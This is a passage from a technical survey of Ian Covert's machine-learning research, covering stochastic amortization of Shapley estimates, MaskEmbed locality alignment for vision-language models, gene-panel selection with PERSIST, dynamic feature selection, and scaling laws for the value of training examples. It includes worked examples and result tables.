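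### Learning from noisy estimates

The loss in FastSHAP is specific to Shapley values, whereas ordinary training would work for any kind of score. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that inaccurate answers are good enough for ordinary training if they are right on average. These take much less computation than the large set of correct answers that such training would seem to require. Covert and Chanwoo Kim contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, and Lee, Zou and Hashimoto jointly supervised it.

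Suppose a feature's true score is 30 and a quick estimate is equally likely to come out as 20 or 40. If the network predicts $p$, its average squared error against these estimates is

$$\tfrac12(p-20)^2+\tfrac12(p-40)^2=(p-30)^2+100$$

The noise adds 100 whatever the network predicts, so the best prediction is still 30. If the estimates were biased, say 25 or 45, the best prediction would be 35, and more data would not correct it. Noise also slows training, and very strong noise can prevent it from working at all. In practice each input has only one noisy estimate, and the network averages out the errors across similar inputs.

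The experiments were consistent with this. Networks learned well from KernelSHAP, whose bias shrinks as the sample grows, and from another sampling method, which has no bias. They learned poorly from SGD-Shapley, which has a substantial bias.

On Imagenette, the network's scores were always more accurate than the estimates it learned from. They were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the training estimates used roughly a tenth as many. Covert and colleagues also compared KernelSHAP alone with the network approach on the same computing budget. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the network approach used 2,257 and spent the rest of the budget on training. The network had the lower error on every dataset they tried, from 250 images to 10,000. FastSHAP did about equally well on the same budget, so the newer method's advantage is that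 it is simpler and applies to more problems.

One of those problems is scoring training examples with Data Shapley, which is especially slow because each sample requires retraining a model. With only five samples per example on CIFAR-10, the raw estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the accurate scores, and the network raised this to 0.81. On 10,000 examples from a particle physics experiment, 50 samples were enough for a correlation above 0.9. Earlier studies typically scored fewer than 1,000 examples. The benefit was small with 250 examples, and Covert and colleagues say it is hard to know in advance how much computation to use for the estimates.

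### Locality alignment

At Stanford, Covert used masking to improve image models as well as to explain them. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually contains an image model and a language model. The image model turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the language model works from the embeddings. The most popular image models, CLIP and SigLIP, learned by matching whole images with captions, which doesn't require a patch's embedding to describe that patch. In *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, first posted in October 2024, Covert, Sun, Zou and Hashimoto suspected that this is one reason vision-language models make mistakes about where things are.

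Their remedy comes from the explanation methods. If hiding a patch changes the model's output, the change carries information about what the patch contained. The simplest way to extract this is to learn an embedding for each patch such that the visible patches' embeddings add up to the model's output on the masked image. This is FastSHAP's regression with lists of numbers in place of single scores, and for one choice of masks its solution is the Shapley values. But it worked poorly, because the meanings of patches don't simply add up. Their method, MaskEmbed, replaces the sum with a small network:

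$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\Big[\big\|h_\phi\big(m(g_\theta(x))\big)-f\big(m(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $m$ is a random mask, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are network weights. The formula involves three networks:

- The teacher $f$ is a frozen copy of the original image model. It receives the image with some patches masked.
- The encoder $g_\theta$ starts as another copy. It receives the whole image and outputs an embedding for each patch, and the program then sets the embeddings of the masked patches to zero.
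- The decoder $h_\phi$ is a two-layer transformer that tries to reproduce the teacher's output from the remaining embeddings.

When the mask hides the dog in a picture of a dog and a ball, the decoder can reproduce the teacher's output only if the ball's embeddings describe the ball. Information about the dog in those embeddings would not help, because the teacher's output no longer reflects a dog. In principle, the encoder could pass the raw patches along and the decoder could do all the processing. Covert and colleagues think this doesn't happen because the decoder is small and the encoder starts from good weights.

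The procedure needs no human labels and took less than 1% of the computation used to train CLIP or SigLIP. To test it, Covert and colleagues froze each image model and trained two small networks on top, one to name the kinds of object in each patch and one to name those in the whole image. The scores below are the percentage of each kind that these networks found, averaged across kinds.

| Image model | Patches, before | Patches, after | Whole image, before | Whole image, after |
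|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 46.05 | 52.71 | 55.13 | 57.75 |
| SigLIP SO400M, 384 pixels | 50.25 | 53.00 | 60.53 | 60.62 |
| EVA02 ViT-B | 44.91 | 49.21 | 52.93 | 51.47 |
| MAE ViT-B | 39.46 | 37.80 | 43.53 | 42.33 |

Patch scores rose for all 14 models whose original training used only image-level signals, and whole-image scores rose for ten of them. MAE got worse, but it had been trained to fill in missing pixels, which already requires attention to detail. The decoder was essential. With it, a smaller CLIP model's patch score rose from 44.63 to 46.07, but the score fell to 40.97 when Covert and colleagues averaged the embeddings instead.

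In the additive version, a patch's embedding has a direct meaning, such as how much the patch raises the probability of "dog". With the decoder, the embeddings no longer lie in the same space as the original model's outputs, so CLIP loses its ability to sort images into new categories without extra training. Covert and colleagues say the main disadvantage of MaskEmbed is that this change makes its embeddings "less interpretable", but they accept it because a language model can learn to use them anyway.

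They then built vision-language models around Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. One set of runs used 665,000 training examples and another used about 1.2 million. The versions with MaskEmbed did better on most benchmarks, especially those for locating objects, counting them, judging spatial relations and reading diagrams. The size of the gains is hard to judge because Covert and colleagues plotted the results on charts with a different scale for each benchmark and printed no scores.

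Part of the improvement came from connecting the image model to the language model differently. With the usual connector, MaskEmbed slightly hurt performance, so they used its trained decoder as the connector instead. For a fairer comparison, they gave the original image models a stronger connector made from those models' last two layers. MaskEmbed still did better on diagrams and on all three versions of RefCOCO, a test of locating objects from descriptions, but it no longer did better on some other benchmarks. They kept the image model frozen throughout, and the benefit might change if it were trained together with the language model.

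Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried other ways to improve image models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) trains the image model while it is connected to a language model, then detaches it for use elsewhere. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares two ways of training a connected image model and language model. CLIP produced more accurate maps of where objects are after training on preferences between answers than after training to imitate example answers. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusts an image model while keeping its embeddings close to the originals, so the language model can still use them without a new connector.

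*TraceCLIP* (2026) needs no training. It isolates what each patch contributes to CLIP's summary of the whole image and expresses that contribution in the space CLIP uses for both images and text. A user can then compare a patch directly with a word, which MaskEmbed's embeddings don't allow.

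## The value of one more feature or training example

Explanation methods are applied to a finished model, after someone has decided what to measure and what to train on. Covert has also worked on those earlier decisions, where redundancy matters more. For example, a biologist who pays for each measurement needs to measure only one of two genes whose activity always rises and falls together.

### One set of features for every case

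Covert's early work with Emily Fox was on finding which time series help predict others. *Neural Granger Causality* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict one series from the past of all of them. Each input series has its own group of weights in the network's first layer, and a training penalty pushes the whole group to zero unless the series improves the prediction enough. A series whose weights are all zero can't affect the prediction, so the remaining groups show which series are useful.

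The weights can mislead in the other direction. *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* (2017), a forerunner of the paper, notes that a useless series could have nonzero weights whose effects cancel exactly, though the penalty discourages this. Tank and Covert contributed equally to the later paper and wrote it with Nicholas Foti, Ali Shojaie and Fox. In the 2022 journal version, the method did better than other nonlinear methods on DREAM3, a benchmark of gene activity over time.

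Covert returned to gene selection with a more practical problem, choosing genes for spatial transcriptomics experiments. Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity in place, so researchers can see where in a tissue each type of cell lies. Many of these techniques measure only genes chosen in advance, often less than 1% of the genome. Single-cell sequencing covers far more genes but loses the cells' positions. *Predictive and robust gene selection for spatial transcriptomics* (2023) uses sequencing data to choose which genes to measure in place. Covert and Rohan Gala wrote the paper with Tim Wang, Karel Svoboda, Uygar Sümbül and Lee.

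Their program, PERSIST, trains a network to reconstruct a cell's whole gene-activity profile from a small panel of genes:

$$\min_{\theta,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(a\odot x),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ records which genes are active in a cell, $y$ is the full profile, and $f_\theta$ is the network. The mask $a$ multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1. To choose 64 genes, the program builds the mask from 64 random draws and learns their probabilities $\alpha$ along with the network. At first each draw is spread over many genes. During training, the program gradually lowers a setting called the temperature until each draw settles on one gene and the mask is 1 for the chosen genes and 0 for the rest. The change must be gradual because training works by small adjustments, which are impossible with a yes-or-no choice.

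The input $x$ says only whether a gene is active, because sequencing and spatial methods can give very different counts for the same cell.

Covert and colleagues tested PERSIST on 22,160 neurons from mice and 72,629 from humans, starting from 10,000 genes in each case. Using 64 genes that PERSIST chose without the cell type labels, a classifier correctly identified the type of 74% of mouse cells, among 113 types, and 78% of human cells, among 117. When PERSIST used the labels to choose the genes, accuracy rose to 81% for mouse cells and 82% for human cells.

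Covert and his coauthors trained a model on sequencing data and applied it to 280,327 mouse cells from an existing spatial study, rather than running new spatial experiments with the chosen panels. Using 32 genes, the model predicted with 86.5% accuracy which of the study's other genes were active. This result supports recording each input gene as on or off, though training on the spatial data itself would have increased accuracy by roughly 4 to 6%.

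The panels vary from run to run. In 32 runs that each chose 16 genes, only four genes appeared in at least half of the panels, and 38 appeared just once. Accuracy hardly changed between runs, because many genes carry the same information. A gene's absence from a panel is therefore no evidence that it is unimportant.

### The next test for each patient

PERSIST chooses one panel for every cell, but in an emergency room the most useful test depends on what the earlier ones showed. Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, study how to choose features one at a time for each case. The paper's other authors are Mingyu Lu, Nayoon Kim, Nathan White and Lee. Their rule is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning further ahead. If a patient's known results are $x_S$, the next feature is

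$$i^*=\arg\max_i\ I(Y;X_i\mid X_S=x_S)$$

This is the conditional mutual information from the work on SAGE, but for one patient's actual results instead of an average over all patients.

In an invented example, a patient has four equally likely diagnoses: a bacterial infection, a viral infection, heart failure or a blood clot. The doctor can use three perfectly accurate tests. A blood marker detects either kind of infection, a culture is positive only for the bacterial one, and a scan is positive only for a clot. The table gives each test's information in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers.

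| Test | At the start | If the marker is positive | If the marker is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood marker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Culture | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Scan | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

Under the rule, each patient is tested for the marker first, then gets the culture if the marker is positive or the scan if it is negative. These two tests always give the correct diagnosis, whereas giving every patient the same two tests would do so only 75% of the time.

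Nobody knows these quantities for real patients, so Covert and colleagues train two networks. One chooses the next feature to reveal, and the other predicts the answer from the features revealed so far. The program hides most of the features in complete records, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction loss after each new feature. As in PERSIST, the choice starts as a blend of features and gradually becomes a single one.

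As with SAGE, if the loss is cross-entropy and the predictor is the best possible one, each feature lowers the expected loss by its conditional mutual information. The feature that gives the lowest expected loss is then the most informative one. Perfectly trained networks would therefore follow the greedy rule exactly, even though the procedure never calculates information directly.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error and can in principle plan several steps ahead. The table compares the greedy method with a reinforcement-learning method and the best of five ways to choose one fixed set of features. Scores are averaged over budgets of one to ten features. A score of 100 means cases are ranked perfectly, and 50 means no better than chance.

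| Task | Greedy | Best fixed set | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 93.91 | 92.28 | 85.94 |
| Particle identification | 94.46 | 92.76 | 69.23 |
| Diabetes | 96.03 | 95.91 | 83.07 |
| Bleeding after injury | 72.64 | 71.34 | 60.63 |
| Need for breathing support | 84.48 | 83.10 | 74.44 |
| Response to fluids | 86.59 | 83.27 | 78.13 |

The greedy method came first on every task, but its lead over the best fixed set was only 0.1 to 3.3 points. For bleeding and fluids, the best fixed set was the features with the highest SAGE scores. A hospital would have to weigh these gains against the trouble of choosing tests separately for each patient. The advantage was larger on handwritten digits, where the method reached almost 90% accuracy with 10 of 784 pixels, roughly 10 points more than the next best method.

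### Costs and when to stop

The 2023 method picks a feature without estimating how much it will help, so a doctor can't use it to decide when further tests are no longer worthwhile. In *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), presented at ICLR in 2024, Gadgil, Covert and Lee train a network to estimate how much information a feature would add, measured as the expected fall in loss. After revealing a feature, the program records how much the loss fell, and the network learns to predict this in advance.

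This lets the program divide each feature's information by its cost and stop when the best ratio drops below a chosen threshold. In the invented example, suppose the marker costs 2 and the other tests cost 1 each. The marker now gives 0.5 bits per unit of cost and the culture gives 0.81, so the culture is a better first test than the marker. Starting with the culture, then using the scan and finally the marker only as needed, settles the diagnosis at an average cost of 2.75, compared with 3 when starting with the marker.

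Gadgil and colleagues also let the program use information available from the start, such as a patient's age. On Imagenette photographs, their method was almost 97% accurate with an average of about 15 of 196 patches. It did better than the 2023 method on the datasets they tried, although part of this lead may come from flexible stopping. Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, warn that a method with an average budget can use more features on hard cases than one with a fixed limit, and so do better without having learned to choose features better. This matters less for Gadgil and colleagues' tests with unequal feature costs, where they gave every method a fixed budget.

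### Features that help only together

Suppose two tests each come out positive half the time, independently of each other, and a patient is ill exactly when the results differ. Knowing one result leaves the chance of illness at 50%, so neither test is informative alone, but both results together determine whether the patient is ill. A greedy rule would choose any slightly informative third test over either of these. If there were no third test and the rule had a stopping threshold, it would stop before running either one.

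A similar problem arises when a feature is useful only for showing which feature to select next. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) analyses a case where only one of $d$ ordinary features matters for a given patient, and an indicator identifies which one. The indicator alone gives no information about the answer, so the greedy rule starts with a random ordinary feature. With ten ordinary features, it needs three selections 90% of the time, while starting with the indicator would never require more than two.

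Covert and colleagues knew that the greedy rule comes close to the best possible rule only under certain assumptions about the data. Gadgil and colleagues likewise say they can't guarantee its performance in general. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Aronsson and Chehreghani built a method that plans the whole sequence of tests and compared it with seven others on 12 datasets. It did better than one-step methods where a feature's value depended on later choices, but was only competitive with them elsewhere. In one test, another planning method, *BRiG-AFA* (2026), was less accurate than a one-step baseline at budgets of 2 and 4 but more accurate at 8 and 16.

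One could also keep the rule simple but change the score. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes a score that measures how much a feature would add if all the other features were already known, averaged over their likely values. Each of the two tests in the first example then scores a full bit. But the score ignores costs, and it gives two identical features zero each, even if they are the only useful ones.

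*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made these approaches easier to compare. The benchmark includes both of Covert's methods and an artificial dataset that requires looking ahead. It also gives every method the same separate classifier, because a method that trains its own predictor might score well through better predictions instead of better feature choices.

### How a training example's value changes

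At Stanford, Covert asked a similar question about training examples. Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over training sets of many sizes, so it doesn't show any change in that example's value as the dataset grows. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) measures that change. Covert and Wenlong Ji contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Hashimoto and Zou.

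Let $\psi_k(z)$ be the average fall in a model's loss when example $z$ joins a random training set of size $k$. Covert and colleagues propose that

$$\psi_k(z)\approx\frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}}$$

$c(z)$ sets the scale of the contribution, and $\alpha(z)$ sets how quickly it shrinks. Both differ between examples, so the ranking of the most valuable examples can change as the training set grows. For instance, two hypothetical examples might contribute $1/k$ and $0.1/k^{0.5}$. With 25 training examples, the first contributes 0.04 and the second 0.02. Both contribute 0.01 at 100, and at 400 the first contributes 0.0025 and the second 0.005.

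To test the law, they repeatedly trained models with and without each example, on random sets of different sizes. If the law holds, the average contributions should fall along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Across three datasets and three simple kinds of model, the lines accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in the averages. Most exponents were near 1 to 1.5. In logistic regression, examples near the boundary between two classes tended to keep their value longer. Perhaps this is because a large dataset has already fixed the boundary's rough position and only nearby examples can refine it.

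An example's exponent also depends on the model. The correlation between exponents from different kinds of model was at most 0.50, and on the particle data it was close to zero for two of the three pairs. Someone who fits the law using a model that takes little compute therefore can't assume that the same law holds for a different model.

The law was better at ranking examples in larger datasets than at predicting the size of their contributions. Covert and colleagues fitted it on sets of 100 to 1,000 film reviews. Its predictions still correlated well with the true contributions at ten times that size, but the predicted amounts became less accurate beyond 2,500 reviews.

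They also used the law to choose 20 new examples from a pool of 1,000. The table shows the average accuracy gain, in percentage points, for small images (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB).

| Method of choosing | Images, 100 to start | Images, 1,000 to start | Reviews, 100 to start | Reviews, 1,000 to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, for size 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Law, for size 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
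| A version of Data Shapley | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Random | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The examples that helped most in datasets of 100 were hardly better than random ones in datasets of 1,000, as the law predicts. At 1,000, choosing examples by the law worked about as well as choosing them by Shapley scores, so the law had a clear advantage only on very small datasets. On the particle data it had no clear advantage even when the dataset was very small, with a gain of 0.47 points compared with 0.44 for random choice.

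Fitting the law separately to each example takes a hundred or more samples of that example's contribution. A network can need fewer samples because it shares information between examples, as in stochastic amortization. With 10 samples per example on CIFAR-10, the network's estimates of Shapley-type scores had a correlation of 0.893 with accurate ones, compared with 0.857 for plain averaging. With 50 samples, plain averaging had the higher correlation, 0.965 compared with 0.931.

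Covert and colleagues worked with small models and datasets and left large neural networks to later research. They also point out that the law describes an example's value when added to a random dataset, while a developer wants to improve a particular one. Two nearly identical examples could both rank highly, even though the second would add little once the first was included. Dynamic feature selection avoids this problem for features because it recalculates each feature's value after every selection.
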